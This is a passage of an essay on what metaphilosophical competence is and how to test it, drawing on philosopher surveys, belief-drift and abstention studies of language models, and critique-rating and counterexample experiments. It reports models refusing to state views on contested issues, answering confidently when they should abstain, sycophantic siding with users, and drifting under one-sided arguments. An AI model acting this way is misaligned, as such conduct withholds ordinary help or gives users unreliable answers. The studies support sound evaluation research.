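A survey can also test how well philosophers predict each other's opinions. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports such a test from late 2009. Bourget and Chalmers asked the faculty of 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, for their views on thirty questions, and 931 people completed the survey. In a second survey, 216 members of the same group estimated what percentage would favor each answer. To compare the two, Bourget and Chalmers excluded everyone who was undecided or chose some other response, and rescaled the remaining percentages to add up to 100%.

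Individual estimates were off by 14.79 percentage points on average. On a question with two answers, an error of that size is about the difference between expecting an even split and expecting 65 to 35. Many errors also ran in the same direction, so averaging did not remove them:

| View | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |
| There are objective moral facts (moral realism) | 52.9% | 67.0% |
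| One should turn a trolley away from five people toward one | 70.5% | 89.9% |
| Consequentialism is the right approach to ethics | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Deontology is the right approach to ethics | 34.4% | 38.3% |
| Moral judgments motivate people by themselves | 54.0% | 54.0% |

On four of the thirty questions, the group's average estimate was wrong about which view was most popular. On one of these, whether ethics is fundamentally about consequences or about duties, philosophers expected consequentialism to be more popular than deontology. On average, they underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4, so they were not simply assuming that others agreed with them.

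This tested the philosophers' knowledge of their profession, and their accuracy might reflect how well connected they were rather than how good they were at philosophy. It did not test calibration, because nobody asked them how sure they were of their estimates. The result matters more for a reflector who adjusts her own confidence to expert opinion. If she had relied on the average estimate for moral realism, she would have adjusted toward a nearly even split, when the experts with a view favored it by two to one.

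Bayesian truth serum uses such predictions in another way. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be, and an answer earns credit if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. By that rule, moral realism would have earned credit in 2009, while subjectivism about aesthetic value would have lost it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method and proves that, under its assumptions, models that answer honestly and informatively do best. But if the same argument has misled nearly every philosopher, their honest answers will not reveal the mistake.

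### Predictable changes of mind

A reflector's credences, or degrees of confidence, can also be compared with those she expects to have later. Suppose the pork eater has a credence of 40% that eating pigs is wrong, and is about to read a book on the subject. If she expects the book to raise her credence to 60%, she should ask why it is not 60% already. She can rationally expect her credence to change, but the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probability, should be 40%. For example, she might think the book equally likely to leave her at 60% or at 20%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value a *martingale*. There are exceptions. For example, someone who expects a hypnotist to convince her of something should not start believing it in advance.

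A person can expect no change in her credence on average and still be learning. Suppose that eating pigs is wrong and that the pork eater's credences are calibrated. Then the book has a 75% chance of raising her credence that it is wrong from 40% to 60% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 20%, so an observer who knew the truth would expect her credence to rise to 50% on average.

Discussion doesn't always bring this kind of gain. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyzes a simple mathematical model of debate among AI agents, in which their average belief in the right answer is not expected to rise from one round to the next. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this average tends to rise if the agents take account of each other's confidence and are more confident when they are right. This gives the definition some support, since it describes one way that well-placed confidence improves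 reflection.

The same test would be possible on philosophers. The philosophy website PhilPeople compares the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. But respondents chose between accepting a view and leaning toward it, so there are no probabilities to check for drift.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did run the test on six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about three kinds of question: whether real events would happen, whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, and contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite counterarguments. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favored a position, from 0 to 1, at successive steps. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results:

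change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

The Martingale Score, *M*, should be about zero if a model's current belief doesn't help predict how that belief will change. A positive score means that the more strongly a model favors a claim, the more its belief in the claim tends to rise.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions on papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a model's expected change in belief in one step is about 0.08 higher if it starts at 0.9 than if it starts at 0.1, and the effect can build up over many steps. Under the same instructions, every model drifted more on contested opinions than on forecasts, which is a reason not to infer how a model handles values from how it handles facts. Instructions to think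 critically barely helped.

On the forecasting questions, more drift was associated with worse Brier scores, so the test measures something relevant to accuracy there. He et al. could not show this for the decisions on papers, and nobody can check it for contested opinions. Random errors in rating the earlier beliefs probably don't explain the positive scores, because such errors would tend to lower *M*. But *M* captures only drift that depends on a model's initial belief. If a model's belief in every claim rose by 0.1, the change would be predictable, but *M* would be zero. The six models tested are also well behind current ones.

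The test examined the beliefs the models expressed, which can differ from the probabilities they assign. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that assigns a 40% probability to one explanation of the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations. That probability could be perfectly calibrated, and the model might still tell a student that the explanation is correct.

Other experiments have found large changes in what models say about moral and political questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 shifted its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts. Changing one's mind after a debate or a book can be rational. But the changes are suspicious if an observer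 could have predicted them from the choice of opponent or reading list, because a good reasoner would already have allowed for hearing only one side.

### Whether there is a right number

It may be a mistake to look for the correct credence in a philosophical claim. If the pork eater gives 21% to the claim that insects count morally, it is hard to say what would make 21% better than 30%. A weather forecaster can look at many days like today, but it is unclear which other claims resemble this one, and whether the pork eater is calibrated depends on how she groups claims. Some philosophers would let her hold a range of credences, but she would then have to defend the ends of the range.

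A reflector may have to judge a claim about what counts as good evidence by the same standard that the claim is about, which is the circularity that also arises in choosing a method. And if there are no moral truths, there is no rate at which moral claims are true for the reflector's confidence in them to match.

A defender of the definition can reply that coherence over time is testable even if no single credence is correct. He et al. found that the models drifted on r/ChangeMyView without needing to know the right answers. If the pork eater's credences keep moving in a direction she could have predicted, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

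That reply is fair, but a reflector can pass the test without being good at philosophy. A dogmatist whose credences never change passes it perfectly. B and C could also pass it for the rest of their lives without ever agreeing on questions 4 to 7, unless they came across enough shared evidence.

An AI may become more coherent by consulting its own previous answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer the same commonsense question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the model received no new information about the question.

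Developers can also train models for consistency, but the effects on judgment have been disappointing. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model at Google DeepMind to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. After training, swapping the order of the two options reversed its verdict on 6.6% of difficult moral choices, down from 14.3%. But when it gave advice about personal conflicts, it sided with the person telling the story in 44.0% of cases, only slightly less than the earlier 45.3%. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

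Someone who doubts that there are moral truths could instead try to be calibrated about what she will believe in the future. The pork eater might say that she is 80% confident she will still think it wrong to eat pigs after another year of study. She can check in a year whether she was right, and after many such predictions she can tell whether she is calibrated. But she would be just as well calibrated if she were about to join a cult and correctly predicted everything it would teach her to believe.

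## Competence as knowing when to stay undecided

On this definition of metaphilosophical competence, a skilled reflector knows which questions she is ready to settle and suspends judgment on the others until she is ready. The pork eater, for example, cannot say why 21% would be a better credence than 30% for the claim that insects count morally. She could leave the question open instead of choosing a number.

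### What suspending judgment involves

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2017) argues that a person suspends judgment on a question exactly when she is inquiring into it. Friedman means this broadly. The question is on the person's "research agenda" if she wants to know the answer and is alert to information that bears on it, even if she is doing nothing about it today. Having no opinion is not enough. A rock has no opinion about insects, but it isn't suspending judgment, and neither was the pork eater before she first wondered about them.

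Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, gives a grammatical reason for the title's claim. People believe *that* it will rain, but they suspend judgment about *whether* it will, so the object of suspension seems to be a question and not a claim. Friedman also points out that someone who has never heard of sulfur can suspend judgment about what the earth's core consists of. Such a person can't be taking an attitude to every possible answer, because she doesn't understand some of them.

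Friedman traces this view to Sextus Empiricus, our main source on the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics. Sextus divided philosophers into those who think they have found the truth, those who say nobody can find it, and the sceptics, who "are still investigating". The word "sceptic" originally meant a searcher. Sextus also reported that the sceptics found tranquillity once they suspended judgment. That fits Friedman's picture less well, since someone at peace with not knowing has less reason to keep looking.

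Matthew McGrath, who argues against Friedman in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, imagines someone who must judge whether an employee should lose his job. Better evidence will arrive next week, and the person judging is afraid of jumping to a conclusion before then, so he somehow makes himself stop being curious. McGrath thinks this person is still suspending judgment. Friedman replies that if he really has no interest left in the question, he has gone back to the "null state" of having no attitude to it.

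Ordinary usage may not settle who is right about the word, but the distinction matters for value reflection. An AI that has suspended judgment about insects and one that has dropped the subject would both decline to answer today, but only the first would be looking out for a good new argument tomorrow. McGrath's manager is in a better position than the second AI, because he has arranged to return to his question whether or not he stays curious.

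### Why suspension is not a probability

Suspending judgment is different from having a credence of 50%, as an example in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (Del Rio, 2022) shows. Suppose a large lottery has exactly one more winning ticket than losing tickets. Someone with a ticket should be slightly more than 50% confident that it will win, but it would be odd for her to believe that it will, and she should suspend judgment instead.

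A defender could say that suspension covers a range of credences around 50%. Friedman argues against this, and del Rio accepts the argument. Suppose a person has no evidence on ten unrelated claims. She may suspend judgment on each of them, on whether all ten are true, and on whether at least one is. But if she gives each claim 50%, she must give about 0.1% to all ten being true and 99.9% to at least one being true. With more claims, these figures get arbitrarily close to 0 and 100%, so suspension would have to include every credence short of certainty. Belief would then require certainty, but it doesn't. Del Rio, for example, believes that his car is where he parked it while admitting that someone could have stolen it.

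The doubtful step is the claim that she may still suspend judgment at 99.9%. Friedman could answer that this figure is no better supported than the ten 50% credences behind it, which were arbitrary. For the same reason, some philosophers use imprecise credences, which are ranges such as 20–70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a state as a committee whose members each hold a definite probability. Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that refusing to name a single number could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one.

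A committee can learn by having each member update on the evidence. If the pork eater's range for whether insects count morally is 20–70%, and she finds evidence twice as likely if they do as if they don't, the range becomes roughly 33–82%. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that a range from 0 to 100%, which a person with no evidence might seem to need, can prevent learning. However strong the evidence, some members started so close to 0 that they stay near it, so the range does not shrink.

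Having a sensible range of probabilities is still different from suspending judgment. Someone may put the chance that a stranger's bus is late at 20–70% without suspending judgment, because she doesn't care whether it is, while the lottery player suspends judgment with an exact probability. A credence, precise or not, describes how strongly a person leans toward an answer, but not whether she has closed the question.

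### When an equally good thinker disagrees

Disagreement is a common reason to reopen a question. Suppose the pork eater is 80% confident that eating pigs is wrong and a friend is 20% confident. They have read the same books, and before they learned that they disagreed, each thought the other was as likely to be right as they were. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*.

David Christensen, who defends a "conciliatory" view of such cases, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill equally and work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, both should become much less confident. Adam Elga holds that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own, so the pork eater and her friend should both end up near 50%. She can't dismiss her friend's view by saying that her own argument refutes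 it, because the argument is what they disagree about.

Thomas Kelly thinks this ignores how well each of them reasoned. Suppose the arguments they have read support a credence of 80%. The pork eater assessed them correctly and her friend did not, yet on Elga's view both must move by thirty points. Kelly counts the friend's opinion as only part of the evidence, alongside the arguments. The pork eater might therefore move to 70%, while her friend should move much further.

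The friend is just as convinced that he assessed the arguments correctly. Kelly can accept this, because people who reason badly often can't tell, and that doesn't deprive good reasoners of their advantage. This is a plausible account of what each person has reason to believe, but it is hard to follow as advice, because both will claim to have reasoned well.

If Elga is right, the pork eater can use her friend's general reliability to work out how much to lower her confidence, so she can know when to stay undecided without being especially good at ethics. If Kelly is right, she has to judge the arguments about pigs well to know how much to lower it, so knowing when to stay undecided depends on other philosophical abilities.

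Conciliation may also require less in ethics than it seems to. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters too, so they may never have regarded each other as equally reliable on the subject. But a cult member could use the same reasoning to dismiss every outsider.

Philosophers disagree about conciliation as well. Imagine that Christensen is 90% confident in it, Kelly is 10% confident, and they regard each other as peers. If Christensen conciliates, his confidence drops to 50%, and it is no longer clear that he should conciliate about anything else. Critics conclude that the view undermines itself.

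Elga replies by exempting the view from its own advice. He compares it to a magazine that rates consumer magazines as well as toasters. If the magazine recommended one toaster and also told readers to trust a rival magazine that recommended another, they could not follow all of its advice. Elga argues that any fundamental method has to support itself in this way, so the exemption is not special pleading. But a reflector must then hold at least one disputed philosophical view without losing confidence in it, however many able people reject it. People with other methods can also claim the same exemption.

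Christensen instead accepts that his view can give people reason to doubt it. Anyone who takes evidence of her own errors seriously may find evidence that she is wrong to do so, but the policy could still be correct. This answers the objection that the view must be false, but someone who is only 50% confident in conciliation still has to decide how far to revise her view about pigs.

### Questions that define a catastrophic mistake

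In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people can't always avoid such difficulties by leaving them to wiser AI systems, because of what DiGiovanni calls "wisdom concepts". Views about these concepts help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly check which views are more correct. Examples include what makes a belief rational, which decision theory to follow, how to allow for possibilities one has never thought of, and metaphilosophy itself.

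DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an AI that shares its developers' values, has made the world safe, and is as capable as possible in every field with objective feedback. The copies are considering acausal trade, a speculative form of cooperation in which agents that cannot communicate reason about each other's decisions. One copy proposes to do whatever serves their values according to the most reasonable decision theory and credences. When the other asks what that means, they consider having some copies of themselves reflect on it, then realize that they are already doing that.

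The two copies try to estimate how likely it is that distant superintelligences who love making pointy shapes make decisions in a similar way to them. The first copy answers 0.213 and gives a brilliant justification. The second asks why the first trusts the principles it used. The first says they work and have earned it good Brier scores in many settings. The second replies that principles don't "work", because they are the standards for deciding what counts as working. Finally, the copies agree to look up what their developers thought and "idealize" those views, but they don't know what idealizing would involve.

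The copies have enough time and intelligence, and they have suspended judgment while inquiring as hard as Friedman or Sextus would require. But they lack a standard for telling whether the inquiry has made progress. DiGiovanni therefore thinks people need to do some of this work in advance, because the first AIs they defer to will start with some attitude to these questions and may pass it on to their successors.

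Another of DiGiovanni's examples shows how a commitment can go wrong when an agent hasn't thought of the alternatives. Bob proposes how to split a sum of money with Alice, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Alice wants to avoid a fight, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She hasn't thought of a better policy, which is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that Bob doesn't profit from making them. If he offers her $21 out of $100 and she accepts such offers 60% of the time, he can expect about $47, less than the $50 he would get from an even split.

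DiGiovanni suggests that an agent should commit only to what a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, a proposal called "really open-minded updatelessness". An updateless agent sticks to the plan it would have judged best in advance, even after learning things that tempt it to change course. A "really open-minded" one can still revise the plan as it better understands what "best" means.

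But the agent has to define "wise", and it may get this wrong. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI commits to doing what a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. It takes this to mean a version with its present hypotheses, way of setting prior probabilities and picture of what exists. Later it stops thinking in terms of prior probabilities, but the commitment still requires it to use them. A definition can also be too loose. If "wiser" meant "whatever I come to think later", the cult member's future self would qualify. DiGiovanni leaves open how much an agent must specify before it commits to anything.

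### When waiting pays

Someone who suspends judgment still has to act. According to Sextus, the sceptics followed appearances and custom. The pork eater can eat beans tonight without settling the question, and change her mind tomorrow. Acting while undecided is harder when she can't undo the action.

Suppose someone is setting up a foundation for animals, and nobody can amend its charter once she signs it. The charter must either include insects or leave them out, and she is 70% confident that it should leave them out. The right charter is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She could sign now or study for another year. Waiting would subtract 0.05, because animals would go without help in the meantime.

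| Choice | Chance of the right charter | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Wait, and learn a lot | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Wait, and learn little | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

Waiting is worthwhile if it raises her chance of being right by enough to outweigh the loss from delay, which here means raising it above 0.75. If she doesn't know how much she would learn by waiting, she should wait if the chance of learning a lot is at least 23%.

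She should not expect her credence to rise on average, so waiting helps only if what she reads might change which charter she signs. If she learns a lot, there is about a 79% chance that she ends up 85% confident in leaving insects out, and about a 21% chance that she ends up only 15% confident and includes them. Either way, the charter she signs has an 85% chance of being right. If she learns little, the chance that she changes her mind is only about 5%.

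Waiting is more worthwhile when the wrong charter would do harm. If that harm is worth −2, signing now is worth 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, while waiting to reach 0.72 is worth 0.72 − 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.11, so waiting is slightly better even for this small improvement. The same rule also limits how long she should wait. If a wrong charter is again worth 0, and a second year would subtract another 0.05 but raise her chance of choosing the right one only from 0.85 to 0.88, she should sign after the first year unless she expects to learn much more in some later year.

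She has to estimate the 0.85 herself, and someone who is bad at philosophy may also be bad at predicting how much a year of it would help her. A year of bad arguments might lower her chance of being right. DiGiovanni adds that any value an agent puts on discovering possibilities it hasn't yet conceived of will probably be arbitrary, and such discoveries may be the main reason to wait. Ord and Dai's disagreement about the Long Reflection depends partly on a similar estimate for humanity as a whole.

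### Whether language models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this skill in 20 language models. It used 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others contain a false assumption, have no known answer, or depend on personal viewpoint. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing weight.

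Models generally did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled with the other kinds of question. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they started from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then answered confidently.

The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but more recent work has found the same pattern. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models good at solving complete problems abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of problems with missing information. Extra training helped, but one model still abstained in only 63.6% of cases after it, despite noticing that something was missing in 77.8%. When Gu and colleagues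 trained models to decide first whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't, the models almost always abstained once they had noticed that information was missing.

Incentives are part of the explanation. If training rewards only correct answers, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0.4, guessing scores higher on average only when the guess has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under a standard training method, however, one small model learned to abstain on everything. Arora and colleagues changed the method so that training would still strongly reward solving problems even when a model had nearly stopped attempting them. On competition mathematics, the most cautious setting reduced wrong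 answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

They also tested irreversible choices, using the puzzle game Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. A model trained only to win won 67.4% of games and lost 17.0%, often by gambling in the last few turns. A model trained with half credit for surviving without finishing won 77.4% and lost 6.0%. Caution increased wins, perhaps because safer positions are easier to win from.

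Each of these tests needs a key showing when to abstain. The mathematics problems have answers, and anyone can see that the dog's weight is missing, but nobody has a key for philosophy. *AbstentionBench* includes moral dilemmas but counts them as subjective questions, whose right answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience. Someone who believes in objective moral truth would reject that label, and might give a model more credit for arguing well for an answer than for declining to give one.

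### Trained neutrality

A model can also decline to answer because its developers trained it to avoid controversy. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that a Claude model, asked about abortion, said it aims to remain neutral because reasonable people disagree, and offered to provide facts instead. A thoughtful person who had suspended judgment might say the same. Distinguishing suspended judgment from trained avoidance requires seeing what happens when the circumstances change.

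In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to choose a side on controversial issues, first without arguments and then with arguments from an encyclopedia's debate site. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time and on sanctuary cities 68.9% of the time. Other models almost never refused. Claude's refusals disappeared when they added arguments, even when they gave it equal numbers for each side.

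Balanced arguments should not make someone who has suspended judgment ready to choose. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to refuse questions about its political views, and the result fits that explanation. Alternatively, the model may have treated the second task as assessing documents rather than giving its own opinion. In either case, its refusals were not a reliable sign that it regarded the question as open.

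The opposite failure also occurred. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, it sided against the law every time. After the researchers added one argument in favor, it did so only 6.7% of the time. A person who went from always opposing the law to almost always supporting it because of one argument would probably have done better to be undecided.

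## Competence as catching one's own conceptual errors

Suppose the pork eater considers going back to pork, from a farm that kills its pigs in their sleep. She reasons that an act is wrong only if it harms someone, and that a painless death doesn't harm a pig, because the pig feels nothing. The argument seems fine until she applies it to a sleeping hermit whom nobody would miss. To call his murder wrong, she has to say that death harms him even though he feels nothing. But then "harm" covers more than pain, and she hasn't shown that a painless death doesn't harm the pig.

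A conceptual error is a mistake in using or analyzing a concept, as opposed to a mistake of fact or calculation. Some would define metaphilosophical competence as the ability to catch such errors in one's own reasoning.

Noticing that she used "harm" in two senses doesn't tell her whether she may eat the pork. Perhaps death harms only creatures whose plans it interrupts, and then her conclusion could be right even though her argument was bad. A friend who answers only that killing pigs is wrong has disagreed with her without finding any error. The ability to catch one's own conceptual errors is easier to test than calibration about ethics, because people who disagree about whether killing pigs is wrong can still agree that she used "harm" in two senses.

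### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, discuss a playful argument to the contrary, with characters from the comic novels of P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
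3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 describes what somebody thinks, and premise 2 seems to describe how reliable she is, so the argument appears to derive an "ought" from an "is".

Premise 1 uses the word "ought" only to report a belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the pope believes in God. Three human raters scored the critique that premise 1 already makes an "ought" claim 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

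The problem is in premise 2. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about train times, the premise would be an ordinary factual claim. But she also has moral beliefs, so for the argument to work, premise 2 must imply the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters scored a critique along these lines 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It noted that premise 1 describes a belief, which should have settled the matter, but claimed that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through the belief's content. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without thinking very much. When they added worked examples to the instructions, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

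Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is". A test that checked only their conclusion would give them the same score.

### Rating arguments without settling the question

Cooper and colleagues want to improve how AI models reason about conceptual questions, which have no accessible ground truth or accepted method, but on which people can still make progress through argument. They can't grade a model on whether utilitarianism is true, but they think people can judge an argument about utilitarianism more easily than utilitarianism itself, especially if they know what the argument is responding to.

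Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases, or that it doesn't handle infinite amounts of happiness well. Whatever people think of the theory, they can probably agree that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection depends less on intuition. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said her theory covers only finite cases.

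The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 argumentative texts, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality* is how badly the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
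- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is how much of what the critique asserts is true.
- *Clarity* is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- *Dead weight* is how much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument.
- *Single issue* is whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- *Overall* is how good the critique is, all things considered.

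Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the text's case that the critique refutes. For example, one text defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without strategizing. A critique imagines a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance, she should vote only for A, even though she approves of B. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, gave the critique 0.5 for centrality, because the text has other arguments, and 0.67 for strength. The product is about 0.34, and she rated the critique 0.35 overall.

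Under these rules, an entirely true critique can be nearly worthless because it attacks a side issue, while a critique with several false statements can still refute the text. Appeals to authority add no strength, so pointing out that most philosophers reject a view doesn't count as an objection to it.

To test how much the ratings depended on the rater, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement by a weighted average of the gaps between ratings, with the overall score usually counting for half. Initially, each rater was between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average. After seven or eight hours of meetings and some written discussion, these distances fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. The raters were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. In one case, raters with opposite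 views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about its strength, as the approach requires.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of a text that argues poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and calls it counterintuitive that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling the example was, and nobody could point to a mistake that would settle it. Similar disagreements might be more common among raters less alike than these six, four of whom wrote the paper together.

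Cooper and colleagues then had language models rate the critiques and compared the results with Cooper's ratings. One measure uses pairs of critiques of the same text. If Cooper rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model that preferred the worse one lost 0.7, and a model that preferred the better one lost nothing. Some of the average losses were:

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
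| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Newer and larger models generally did better, but the margins of error are about 0.02, so the order of the top few models means little. GPT-5 still fell short of the human raters. Its ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on average, while Caspar Oesterheld's differed by only 0.139 on the same critiques.

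Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

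A model could also have scored well just by recognizing a critique's style, because the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the long ones that the team wrote were almost always strong. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a later version with 763 human-written critiques of 287 texts. That removes one clue, but the scores still measure agreement with a single reference rater. Developers have also released much stronger models since Cooper and colleagues compiled their ranking in September 2025, and the dataset, which the team posted in July 2026, may be too easy for these models.

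### The Counterexample Game

Rating critiques exercises only the part of philosophical reasoning that Dai calls evaluation. A reflector also has to find errors and repair them. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald 2026) tests both skills with a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player tries to fix the definition.

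The experiment started with short definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, expert, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds at a time. In longer games of 50 rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random.

One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. A model objected that a stressed professional poker player may not be having fun but is still playing a game. Drucker and Mahowald had five humans and Opus judge this counterexample, and all of them accepted it. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five humans said that this isn't a game, so the definition correctly excludes it. Opus accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental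 psychologists classify make-believe as playing a game.

The human judges, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, assessed 60 counterexamples from Opus's games against itself. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. A human and Opus disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

The human judges also disagreed with one another. One definition was that to accuse people is to say they did something wrong, and the supposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three judges accepted the counterexample, one rejected it, and the fifth noticed that the definition was ambiguous. It could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong. Pairs of judges agreed on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. Opus was much more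 lenient than the humans, but it agreed with their majority on 68%, about as often as they agreed with each other.

More rounds did not produce better definitions. In the 50-round games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. It judged 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and 9% at the end, and humans would probably have accepted fewer. Letting the models see the earlier rounds didn't help. Some definitions returned to earlier versions, and the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

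Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, so a falling rate isn't bad in itself. But the models kept producing invalid ones, and the repairs added clauses for problems that didn't exist. This happened partly because the instructions required a counterexample and a revision in every round. A competent reflector can say that she has found nothing wrong, or that an objection fails.

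Drucker and Mahowald think human philosophers, by contrast, have improved their analyses over long periods, for example of causation. But they did not ask people to play the same game. Williamson's complaint about decades of ever longer definitions of knowledge also sounds much like their description of the models. If he is right, the models' results may reflect a weakness in the method as well as in the models.

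### The order of the cases

Experiments on human philosophers have mostly examined a simpler mistake, which is letting something irrelevant change one's judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order. The order shifted all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

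*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Every participant saw a case called Switch, in which someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people toward one. They also saw one of two other cases, in which someone puts a person in the boxcar's path by pushing him (Push) or by opening a trapdoor beneath him (Drop). Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

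| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specializing in ethics who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers who rated their two cases the same | 42% | 52% |

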